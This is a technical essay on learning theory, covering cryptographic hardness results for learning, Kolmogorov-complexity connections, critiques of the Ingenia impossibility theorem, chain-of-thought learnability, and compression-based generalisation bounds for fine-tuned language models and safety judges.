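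In 1989 Kearns and Valiant extended the argument to much simpler rules, using public-key encryption. In the RSA system, anyone can encrypt a number, but only someone who knows two secret primes can decrypt it. Anyone can therefore produce unlimited labelled examples by encrypting random numbers and recording whether each original number was odd or even. A learner that used these examples to predict "odd" or "even" for new encrypted numbers, even slightly better than chance, would break RSA. Yet someone who knows the primes can compute the answer with quite a simple device, once the input has been suitably prepared. Kearns and Valiant concluded that, if RSA or a related system is secure, no efficient algorithm learns all logical formulas, all finite automata (machines with a fixed number of internal states) or all threshold networks of a certain small depth.

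Later results cover even simpler networks. They rely on the apparent hardness of certain search problems on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Klivans and Sherstov (2006) covered networks with one hidden layer, and Chen, Gollakota, Klivans and Meka (2022) covered networks with two hidden layers whose inputs follow a bell curve. So an efficient learner with a guarantee can't have "all small networks" as its hypothesis class, even when the inputs are well-behaved. If the class Kosoy has in mind exists, its definition must involve more than size.

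These theorems are worst-case in that they rely on functions cryptographers designed to be hard to learn. Every efficient learner fails on a pseudorandom function for nearly every key. A person shown 9,300 inputs and outputs of AES couldn't predict the next output either, and nobody has shown that such functions make up an important part of what a capable person learns.

### One-way functions and short programs

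If one-way functions did not exist, something close to Solomonoff's learner would be efficient. The connection is a time-limited measure of simplicity, Kᵗ(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints the bit string x within t steps, where t is a fixed polynomial in the length of x. A million bits that repeat 01 have a very low Kᵗ. So do a million bits generated from a 128-bit AES key, because a short program containing the key prints them. To anyone without the key, those bits look like coin flips, but a million actual coin flips nearly always have a Kᵗ close to a million. An efficient way to compute Kᵗ would therefore distinguish the pseudorandom string from coin flips.

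Liu and Pass proved a converse in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), showing that one-way functions exist if and only if every efficient algorithm fails to compute Kᵗ on a noticeable fraction of random strings. Much of cryptography can therefore be secure exactly when it is hard to find the simplest fast explanation of the data.

Impagliazzo and Levin showed in 1990 that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient algorithm could predict what comes next in data from any source that a fixed, efficient program can simulate. On average over the data, it would predict almost as well as someone who knew the program. This guarantee would be very general, but it wouldn't cover actions or rare cases.

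Complexity theory can't yet rule out an efficient learner with guarantees. A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove P ≠ NP. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm could find the smallest circuit that fits any set of examples, and the PAC formula would then guarantee good predictions. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, lists P versus NP among the problems that AI had not solved by early November. The closest result so far came on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes this as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The result shows that the permanent, a particular function of a table of numbers, has no small circuit made only of additions and multiplications, but it doesn't establish whether one-way functions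 exist.

### Which assumptions survived 2026?

Every hardness theorem for learning depends on an assumption, so refuting that assumption can leave the theorem's conclusion unsupported. Several of these assumptions changed status in the autumn of 2026.

| Assumption | What is hard to learn or fit if it holds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Networks or formulas of a prescribed shape | Open |
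| One-way functions exist | All small circuits, in any form | Open |
| RSA or factoring is hard | Formulas, automata, shallow threshold networks | False for large quantum computers; possibly in doubt for ordinary ones |
| Unstructured lattice problems are hard | Networks with one or two hidden layers | No better attack known |
| Structured lattice problems are hard | Some very shallow pseudorandom functions | Weakened, mostly for quantum computers |
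| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Small decision trees; exact speed limits for training | Refuted |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Polynomial rules that fit noisy examples | Proved |

3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each naming three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. According to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes time of about 2^(n·log log n/√log n), ignoring constant factors. This exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so the algorithm refutes ETH and therefore also a stronger version called SETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation.

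The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't affect the codebreaking argument, which requires only that breaking the cipher takes more than polynomial time. The algorithm itself still takes far more than polynomial time. It also makes no practical difference. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's fastest version amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

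The learning results that did use ETH or SETH mostly concern finer distinctions. In 2017, Backurs, Indyk and Schmidt used SETH to argue that solving certain standard training problems to high accuracy takes time that grows roughly as the square of the number of examples. That lower bound is now unproven, but it may still be true. As Computational Complexity notes, the failure of the hypotheses doesn't make their consequences false. In 2022, Koch, Strassle and Tan used a version of ETH to show that learning small decision trees is hard when the learner's output must also be a small tree. The premise of that proof has failed too, but in 2023 they proved a similar result from NP-hardness, which still stands.

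The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists among OpenAI's October results, strengthens the case for hardness. The conjecture held that even approximate solutions to certain puzzles are NP-hard to find. In 2011, Diakonikolas, O'Donnell, Servedio and Wu used it to show that learning threshold rules based on polynomials of a fixed degree is hard. Even if one such rule fits nearly all the examples, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find one that fits noticeably more than half. Now that the conjecture has been proved, this result depends only on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

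In November, an internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption faster. The algorithm runs in about n^(log n) time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2^n. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest current US standards this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Anthropic found no improved attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. The theorems about networks with one or two hidden layers rely on unstructured lattices, so the new algorithm doesn't undermine them. Some of the shallow pseudorandom functions that Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen built in 2012 use structured lattices, so their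 security against quantum learners is now less certain. CIRG also mentions slightly faster attacks by ordinary computers that exploit the refutation of ETH.

The results of Kearns and Valiant are less secure. A large quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently with an algorithm known since 1994, so their theorems never applied to learners with such a computer. In early December, US and British agencies confirmed a further discovery that affects cryptography now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British agency's technology chief declined to name the algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the discovery affects anything using RSA or elliptic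 curves. If ordinary computers can break RSA, the 1989 proofs based on it lose their premise. Their conclusion for formulas would survive, because the lattice results also imply it. The general theorem about small circuits would lose its support only if every candidate one-way function failed.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues tried to close the gap between artificial functions and human abilities in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They claim to prove that no efficient method can learn human-like behaviour from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method and as many examples as she likes. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person showed in it.

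Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A of length at most K such that

P(A(s) ∈ Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

where B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ contains those that would be human-like in situation s, and n is the size of the description of the situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random behaviour. The margin ε(n) may be small, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. So she only has to do a little better than chance, and her method may fail on most attempts, provided that it succeeds often enough for repetition to help.

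The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a number k and a source of labelled examples (x, y), where y is 0 or 1. Either some efficient program of length at most k always predicts y from x, or no program of that length predicts y more than very slightly better than a coin flip. The problem is to decide which case holds. A 2022 theorem by Hirahara implies that this is intractable.

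Suppose Dr. Ingenia has an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. She treats x as the situation and y as the behaviour, so chance performance is one half. She runs her method with K = k and tests the resulting program on fresh examples. Some of her attempts will noticeably beat one half if a perfect program exists, and none can if it doesn't. Her method therefore lets her decide whether a perfect program exists, which is an intractable problem, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the method can't exist. The argument resembles the one about codebreaking but relies on NP-hardness instead of cryptography, so the events of 2026 don't undermine it.

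The reduction is sound for a learner that works on every source of examples. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that Dr. Ingenia needs a learner for only one source, human behaviour. Her method could work there and fail on the sources in Perfect-vs-Chance. He points out that the proof uses no facts about people. If "human behaviour" were replaced with "labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs sorted by content, the same proof would imply that image classification is intractable too, although neural networks have classified ImageNet successfully since 2012. The proof would also apply to telling bright pictures from dark ones, which is easy.

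Van Rooij and colleagues defend the theorem by emphasising that the source isn't completely arbitrary, because an efficient program must be able to generate the examples. Guerzhoy replies that this condition is far too weak, since it admits labels produced by a cryptographic function, or strings of symbols that no person would write. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that Dr. Ingenia's idealised conditions make the task easier than it really is, so their result is a lower bound on the real difficulty. But as Guerzhoy notes, the theorem makes the task harder in another respect by requiring success on every source that an efficient program can generate.

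Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive. The problem is especially clear because the definition sets a low bar, and language models already predict human writing far better than chance. No finite success can contradict a theorem about how difficulty grows with n, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that growth for human behaviour.

To repair the proof, someone would have to show that human behaviour contains functions that are hard to learn. People can carry out AES with pen and paper, for instance, and nobody could learn to predict their answers without the key. Guerzhoy doubts that such examples are interesting if the key is kept secret. A capable AI doesn't need to guess the key, only to do the calculation as well as a person can when given it. He adds that a repaired proof would have to deal with inductive bias, since a learner suited to human data may succeed where a blind search fails.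 He doesn't claim to have shown that human-like behaviour is learnable.

### When the data show the working

Guerzhoy also remarks that someone using pen and paper leaves intermediate steps, which may make the task easier to learn. Such steps can make learning much easier. For example, a circuit might have 128 input bits and 1,000 gates, each of which combines two earlier bits into a new one. Learning such circuits from inputs and final answers alone is intractable in general if one-way functions exist. But if each example also lists the output of every gate, in order, the learner can work out one gate at a time. Each gate has at most about ten million candidate rules (640,000 pairs of earlier bits times 16 ways to combine two bits), and the learner keeps one that fits all the examples.

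By the PAC formula, 2.8 million examples are enough to limit the error at each gate to one in 100,000, with an equally small chance of an unlucky sample. Over 1,000 gates, these errors add up to at most 1%. If every gate is right on the true intermediate values, the learned circuit reproduces the computation, so it gives the right answer at least 99% of the time. The codebreaking argument doesn't apply here because it assumed that the learner sees only the labels and not the intermediate values.

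Malach used this idea in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023). He proved that even very simple predictors, which choose each next symbol using a weighted sum of the symbols before it, can learn any function that a computer can calculate efficiently. The theorem assumes that the training data contain a chain of intermediate symbols, each of which such a predictor can get right. Malach measures a function's difficulty partly by how long this chain must be.

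Long computations often apply the same rule repeatedly. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) models them with one fixed rule that produces each new symbol from the preceding ones, with the last symbol as the answer. If the learner is given the whole chain of symbols, every step is an example of the rule, so the number of chains it needs hardly grows with their length. The paper gives a simple class of rules that can express any computation and that an efficient algorithm can learn from complete chains. For threshold rules, learning is tractable from complete chains but, under a cryptographic assumption, hard from final answers alone. The guarantees require that some rule in the class produced the chains and that new problems come from the same source as the training problems.

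Learners don't always need to see every step. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, work done at Microsoft by Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, analyses semiautomata, which move between states as they read symbols. One example is a counter that keeps a running total and starts again after 6. The learner has to predict the outcome of a long sequence. It splits the sequence into shorter ones, learns to solve those, and combines the solutions. If it can ask about intermediate states as it goes, the amount of feedback it needs grows more slowly than any fixed power of the sequence's length.

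They also consider a learner that starts from a pretrained model and can only check whether final answers are correct. If it trains directly on long sequences, it improves only if the model already has a reasonable chance of solving one. With a curriculum, the model needs such a chance only on short blocks. For example, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 1,000 steps without a mistake about once in 10^46 attempts, but 30 steps about once in 24.

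These theorems make a guarantee for a very general learner look much less hopeless, but they apply only where the learner has access to the right intermediate steps or a way to check answers. A worked solution in a textbook comes close to the traces that Malach, Joshi and colleagues assume, but a radiologist's report gives only the diagnosis and a few reasons, leaving out nearly everything her brain did to recognise the tumour.

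## How much do the proved bounds say about today's neural networks?

The hardness theorems don't rule out an efficient learner that does well on the data people care about, and neural networks seem to be one. But for a trillion-parameter network, the simplest PAC formula gives an error bound of 111%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%. Over the past decade, theorists have looked for formulas that take into account more than the number of possible networks. They now have informative bounds for some language models with billions of parameters, although testing a model on new examples usually gives a better estimate of its error.

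### Networks that fit noise

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomly relabeled all the training images in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They then trained standard image classifiers on these images without changing any settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly but were wrong on 90% of new images, the same rate as random guessing. With the true labels, the same networks and training method produce good classifiers.

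The experiment rules out any explanation based only on the size of the network and the number of images. A bound of that kind has to hold for the random labels, where the training error is 0% and the true error is 90%, so it must allow a gap of 90 points. It allows the same gap for the true labels, so it is useless there. Nor can these networks be limited in effect to simple rules, because, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, they would then have had a high training error on the random labels. Regularization, which means adding penalties or other constraints that discourage complicated solutions, isn't the explanation either, because Zhang and colleagues found that networks can generalize well without it.

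A useful bound therefore has to depend on the data, or on the particular network that training finds.

### The limits of uniform convergence

Most classical bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means that training error and true error are close for every rule in some set at once. A theorist can shrink this set from every rule the network could express to those that training is likely to produce, which should give a tighter bound. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) proves that even bounds over the smaller set can fail completely.

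In their simplest kind of example, each input contains a signal that reveals its label, along with random noise in thousands of other coordinates. Gradient descent, the standard method of training networks in small steps, produces a classifier that uses the signal but also fits the noise in its training inputs. New inputs have unrelated noise, so this does little harm, and the classifier's true error is below some small ε. Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set gives a set that was equally likely to be drawn, but the classifier gets every example in it wrong. Uniform convergence would require the classifier's error on this reversed set, which is 100%, to be close to its true error. Any such bound must therefore allow a gap of at least 1 − ε, even though every classifier it covers has true error below ε.

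This doesn't contradict the classical theorem that learning requires uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the theorem is about whether a problem is learnable in general, not how one algorithm performs on one distribution. Nagarajan notes in his thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), that uniform convergence may still work if training includes explicit regularization. The result also doesn't rule out proving a bound for a modified version of the network, and most of the later progress has come from doing that.

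### Bounds from compression

The basic PAC proof divides δ, the allowance for bad luck, equally among all the rules. A PAC-Bayes bound divides it according to a prior, which is a set of weights that someone fixes before seeing the data. In the compression form, a rule whose description takes C bits gets the share 2^(−C), the same weighting that Solomonoff used. For any one rule, Hoeffding's inequality says that the true error exceeds the error on m training examples by t or more with probability at most e^(−2mt²). Setting this equal to δ·2^(−C) and solving for t gives

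t = √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

With a suitable code, the shares add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, this limit holds for all rules at once, regardless of how the learner found its rule or how many others it tried. Even a very large network gets a good bound if it fits the data and has a short description.

The formula also handles the random labels correctly. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images, and a random choice among ten labels carries about 3.3 bits. Nearly every random labelling therefore takes about 166,000 bits to describe, and a network that reproduces it can't have a much shorter description. The formula then gives a gap of about 107%, so the bound is vacuous. The true labels may have a much shorter description, but the bound improves only if someone finds it.

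*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave the first informative bounds for networks with millions of parameters and only tens of thousands of training examples. The bounds apply to a randomized network, whose weights vary slightly around central values each time it makes a prediction. If small changes in the weights hardly affect the predictions, the weights don't need to be specified precisely, which has the same effect as a shorter description. Dziugaite and Roy searched for the randomized network with the best bound, so their result covers that network and not the one that ordinary training had produced.

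*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) extended compression bounds to language models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The best bound showed that the model's first guess at the next token (a word or part of a word) is wrong at most 96.17% of the time, compared with 99.99% for a random guess. Measured in bits per token, the bound was 12.09, compared with 15.62 for random guessing, which is equivalent to narrowing about 50,000 equally likely tokens down to about 4,400. These bounds are barely informative, and they apply only to a heavily compressed model. For the uncompressed model, the bound on the error was 100%.

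A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues counted individual tokens instead of whole documents as data points. That gave them far more data and let them compress the models less, and they reached informative bounds for models as large as the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2-70B. However, those bounds only cover the average loss on newly drawn next tokens for contexts already in the training data, not the loss on new documents.

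### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Much of the recent improvement in language models comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model tries to solve problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives the first informative bounds for this kind of training on models with billions of parameters.

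Zhu and colleagues use the compression argument to prove their theorem, but they have to account for both the choice of problems and the random sampling of the model's tokens. The sampling complicates the argument because the odds of each token depend on the model's weights, so the randomness is different for every possible model. They separate it from the model with the Gumbel-max trick. For each possible next token, they draw a random number from a fixed distribution and add it to the model's score for that token. The token with the highest total becomes the output.

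Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" a probability of 30%. Their scores are the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.36 and −1.20. If the random numbers are 0.1 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no", the totals are −0.26 and 0.30, so the output is "no", which has the higher total. Over all possible draws, the probability that the output is "yes" is exactly 70%. Once the random numbers are given, each answer is a fixed function of the problem and the model. The random numbers come from the same distribution for every model, so they can count as part of the data in the proof.

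Zhu and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality once to the problems and once to the random numbers, with half of δ for each. For m training problems and n sampled answers to each, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

Here C is the length in bits of the update, the change that training made to the original model. The term 2 ln C accounts for having to state that length.

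With 10,000 problems, δ = 0.05, and so many answers per problem that 1/√n is negligible, the gap for an update of 100 bits is at most √((69.3 + 9.2 + 3.7) / 20,000), or about 0.06, so a model that solves 80% of its training problems would solve at least 73% of new ones from the same source. For an update of a million bits, the bound is about 5.9, which guarantees nothing because two accuracies can't differ by more than 1. As a rule of thumb, keeping the bound below ten percentage points allows about one bit of update for every 35 problems.

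Ordinary fine-tuning goes far over this budget. A common economical method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, but even those contain too many numbers. So Zhu and colleagues trained their models in stages, starting from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters:

1. They trained a "teacher" by reinforcement learning with ordinary LoRA.
2. They trained a "student" to imitate it. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provided feedback on every token. The student's update, in a format called TinyLoRA, had only 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in total.
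3. They rounded each number to one of five values and compressed the resulting list. In the programming student, over 80% of the numbers had the same near-zero value, so the list took less than one bit per number.

The theorem applies no matter how the learner found its update, so using a large teacher does not increase C. The students kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy, and their updates were on average almost 15,000 times more compressible than the teachers'. Training the compact update by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, gave bounds about 15% lower.

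| Domain | Training problems | Update in bits | Gap from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 points |

The gaps include 2.2 points that arise because Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 training problems, with 64 answers to each, rather than on all of them. The gaps match the published finding that the bounds lie within 6–11% of the students' measured accuracy. The bounds are also 9–51% above the original model's accuracy, so the students must have learned something that carries over to new problems. Some of it may be fairly superficial, such as putting the answer in the required format, since a correct database query in the wrong format doesn't count.

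### What the update leaves out

These bounds are much tighter than the early ones for GPT-2, mainly because C measures only the update. The theorem takes Qwen3.5-4B as given, just as the earlier proofs took a programming language as given. If C also included the original model's four billion parameters at 16 bits each, the gap for mathematics would be about 25,000%. Nearly all of the student's ability in algebra or English was already in the original model, and the bound doesn't explain how the original model learned it.

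This matters for the dispute between Byrnes and Kosoy because Kosoy hopes for a simple mathematical description of the hypotheses that deep learning favours. In the work of Zhu and colleagues, the favoured hypotheses are the models that differ from Qwen3.5-4B by a short update. That definition is precise but not simple, because it includes billions of parameters that nobody can summarize.

In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), Madras, Safyan and Zhang went further and changed no weights. They searched for a good prompt for detecting hate speech with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and their bound penalized prompts to which a language model assigns low probability. The best result was for "Is this hate speech?", with an error of at most 46.8% at 90% confidence, compared with a measured test error of 11.2%. A longer prompt, optimized for accuracy alone, had a vacuous bound of 163%. *Certification-Enhanced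 Generalization Bounds* (2026) takes a related approach in its hate speech experiments, training only a classifier on top of ready-made language models such as Gemma-4-E2B.

### Which model does the bound cover?

The Gemini bound covers the model people use, together with its new prompt. Zhu and colleagues' bounds cover the compressed student, while the more accurate teacher has no guarantee.

The same is true of *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026). A judge here is a model that labels another model's output as safe or unsafe. Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned five judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on four collections of labelled examples. Their most compact update for an 8-billion-parameter judge took 80 bits, which consisted of one number for each of 32 layers, rounded to −1, 0 or 1, and one scale for all the layers.

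On the largest collection, with about 300,000 examples, the compressed judges had error bounds of 17–23% and measured test errors of 16–21%. On the smallest, with 792 examples, the bounds were 36–40% and the measured errors 14–20%. Every bound for a judge with an ordinary LoRA update was vacuous, even though those judges were wrong only 14–15% of the time on the largest collection. A company could deploy the compressed judge and have a guarantee for the model it uses, but it would have to accept two to seven more errors per hundred cases.

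Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, found a way to bound the original model without changing it. They train a simpler surrogate that has a good bound of its own, and then measure how often the two models disagree on inputs without labels. Whenever the original is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. So

error of the original ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement

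and a sample of unlabelled inputs is enough to bound the last term.

For an image classifier trained on CIFAR10, with a measured error of 5.84%, this method gave a bound of 35% with a compressed surrogate and 28% with a PAC-Bayes one. An older type of bound, based on the size of the network's weights, gave about 4 × 10^21 percent. The new bounds are still loose when a model is much more accurate than the surrogates that theorists can certify, and they get looser as that gap grows. In this case, the compressed surrogate was wrong on 14.95% of the test images, so the two models must disagree on at least 9 images in 100, and the bound can't fall below 24% however many unlabelled images are available.

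The surrogate's guarantee also depended on pretraining. Bazinet and colleagues first trained it on half of the data, and this training didn't count towards its description length. The best bound then came from an update that improved the surrogate only marginally, if at all. They also obtained informative bounds on Amazon reviews for two small language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2. The loss can't exceed 0.18, and the bounds were 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, against measured losses of 0.012 and 0.010.

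Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, also bound the unmodified model's loss. They use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that approximates a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Their bound adds the model's loss when it runs on this approximation, the error the approximation introduces, and a penalty that depends on how many features the data activate. With 70,000 test sequences, the bound was 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, where guessing gives 15.62, and 13.60 for Google's Gemma-2B, where guessing gives 17.97.

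Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal conclude that sparse, compressible internal representations explain why language models generalize. Their results don't support this very well. For GPT-2, the data activated 24,399 of the 24,576 features in the dictionary, over 99%, so restricting the model to those features rules out very little. They also concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the model would give a tighter bound. On the same sequences, that bound would be less than 7.7 bits, about half theirs.

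### Compared with a held-out test

If Zhu and colleagues had set aside 4,096 of the mathematics problems, less than 1% of the total, and tested the finished student model on them, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a margin of 1.9 points at 95% confidence instead of 10.9. The same test would have worked on the teacher without any compression. Compressing the teacher into a student lowered accuracy by 6–11 points in every domain except database queries, so testing the teacher would have given a higher guaranteed accuracy as well as a smaller margin.

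Compression has an advantage when labelled examples are scarce, because the learner can train on all of them and still get a bound. With 792 examples, Lamb and colleagues found that the compression bound was better by up to 27 points when they set aside only a handful for testing. Testing gave the better bound once they set aside about 80 examples (10%). With 29,000 examples, setting aside about 1% was enough for this. In the largest collection, the two methods stayed within three points of each other.

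Lamb and colleagues argue that compression bounds also reveal something a test cannot. If a 1,000-bit update and a million-bit update get the same test score, they get the same test bound but different compression bounds. In their experiments, the tightness of the bound depended more on the length of the update than on the size of the judge, but this follows largely from the formula, which includes only the former. Their measurements also show that long updates can generalize well. On the largest collection, the ordinary LoRA judges needed between 0.8 and 28 million bits and still made fewer errors on new cases than the compressed judges. A short description is therefore enough to ensure a small gap between training and test performance, but it isn't necessary, and the theorem doesn't explain why most real networks succeed.

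Compression bounds have one theoretical advantage over test results, which is that they hold for all possible updates at once, before training begins. In form, this makes them closer to a guarantee for a learner. But nobody knows a model's accuracy or the length of its update until it has been trained, and the theorem doesn't imply that training will find an update that is both short and accurate. In practice, the bound is a guarantee for one trained model, like a test result.

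Both methods also require the original model to be independent of the examples. If Qwen3.5-4B had already seen some of the mathematics problems during pretraining, its success on them could overstate its ability to solve new ones. Such overlap is hard to rule out for problems from public collections. Lamb and colleagues say only that they aren't aware of any for their benchmarks.

Above all, both methods assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The guarantee for a safety judge no longer holds if someone updates the model it monitors, someone changes that model's instructions, or users start asking different kinds of questions. Compression bounds are therefore not strong guarantees, even when they are informative and apply to efficient training methods. Zhu and colleagues proved a version of their theorem for a different domain, but it requires a sample of problems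 from that domain and a way to check the answers. The formula then no longer includes the length of the update, so the method becomes an ordinary held-out test.

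## Do brains and deep learning show that a stronger guarantee exists?

Kosoy's argument that a stronger guarantee exists, based on how well brains and neural networks learn, has five steps:

1. Powerful general learners exist, namely brains and deep learning systems.
2. No learner is good at every problem, by the no-free-lunch theorems.
3. So there is some class of problems that these learners are good at.
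4. Since the learners are so general, this class probably has a simple mathematical description.
5. A performance bound that holds for every problem in the class would be the guarantee.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, with one reservation about brains. Poggio (2026) points out in *A Perspective* that nobody knows whether everything a brain does is efficiently computable. He suspects that emotion and motivation may be harder to model than language and abstraction. If no efficient program could reproduce some human ability, that ability wouldn't show that an efficient algorithm exists. This reservation doesn't apply to neural networks, because they run on ordinary computers.

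The third step follows easily, because one can always define the class as "the problems on which this learner does well". The program that trains a neural network is short, so this definition is short too, and a bound over the class holds automatically. But the only way to find out whether a problem belongs to the class is to run the learner on it. For the argument to be useful, the description in step 4 must be one that people can check against the world without running the learner, such as "rules that a short program can compute". The generality of brains and networks is only indirect evidence that such a description exists.

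Some further evidence for it comes from Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), who note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that networks of quite different designs often do about equally well on the same task. Some image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical images when they start from the same random noise. So what networks are good at seems to depend little on the details of their design. The data also have features in common. In many languages, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, and images and sounds share statistical patterns that repeat at different scales. They think such shared structure partly explains how one method can learn such different things. But these regularities don't yet define a class with a theorem about it, and Simon and colleagues count a theory of natural data among the field's open problems.

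Step 4 could also be false, because the description may be as complex as the world's data. A class of mostly very long rules can have a short description, such as "all programs of up to a billion bits". But the description would be complex if fast learning relied on a vast number of separate facts about how faces, sentences and falling objects behave. Evolution may have supplied a brain with some of these facts (the human genome holds about six billion bits), and a pretrained model gets them from its training data. The compression bounds for fine-tuned models are consistent with this possibility, since they took billions of pretrained parameters as given.

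Another possibility is that a simple description exists but the bound holds only on average. A learner might do well on nearly all the problems of some kind but fail on a few that no simple condition separates from the rest, so a bound for every problem of that kind would be false. A bound on the average error would still limit the fraction of problems with large errors, though it wouldn't identify them. For example, if the average error over a fixed population of problems is 1%, Markov's inequality implies that at most a tenth of the problems have an error of 10% or more.

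### Concepts that nobody has thought of

Byrnes illustrated his worry about new concepts with the example of an AI in a world where nobody has invented informational entropy, a measure of uncertainty useful for predicting how communication systems perform. The AI could start with every possible way of conceptualising the world and eliminate the bad ones, but there are astronomically many. Or it could explore actively, by noticing unexplained patterns, deciding what to attend to and gradually getting better at finding useful ideas. Byrnes expected only active exploration to reach human level in practice.

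Kosoy replied that he was confusing an algorithm with a condition that an algorithm can satisfy. A capable learner needs a rich space of hypotheses, but it doesn't have to store them or go through them one by one. It might instead add detail to a rough model step by step. She added that AlphaGo's programmers couldn't have anticipated the strategies it discovered and didn't need to.

Solomonoff's error bound supports her on this narrow point. It holds no matter which concepts the program generating the data uses, so it covers entropy even if nobody has thought of that concept. A bound on concept discovery is therefore possible in principle, but no known efficient learner satisfies one.

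No one has proved such a guarantee for the brain or AlphaGo, and Kosoy conceded that a literal one for the brain would be very hard to prove, because a brain need not be a clean implementation of any algorithm. But the lack of a theorem doesn't show that none exists. Simon and colleagues remark that steam engines came before thermodynamics. Still, researchers have been looking since Valiant's 1984 paper, and their failure is some evidence that the task is very hard or impossible. Simon and colleagues answer a similar complaint about deep learning theory by pointing out that the practical successes are recent, and that some of the phenomena that need explaining appeared only in the last few years.

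### Simple functions

An old proposal is that neural networks are good at learning simple functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises evidence that they favour such functions even before training. The probability that a network with random weights computes a particular function falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity, because far more weight settings produce a simple function than a complex one. When the true function is simple, even trying random weights until some fit the data may succeed after relatively few tries.

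Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a more exact connection. It concerns looped transformers, which apply the same layers over and over with a growing memory and can therefore run any program. In the simplest case, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and the total size of the weights is just the number of nonzero ones. Let W be the smallest number of nonzero weights with which such a network can compute a function f. Then

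W ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program for f. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. For a program of a billion bits, the formula gives about 33 million nonzero weights.

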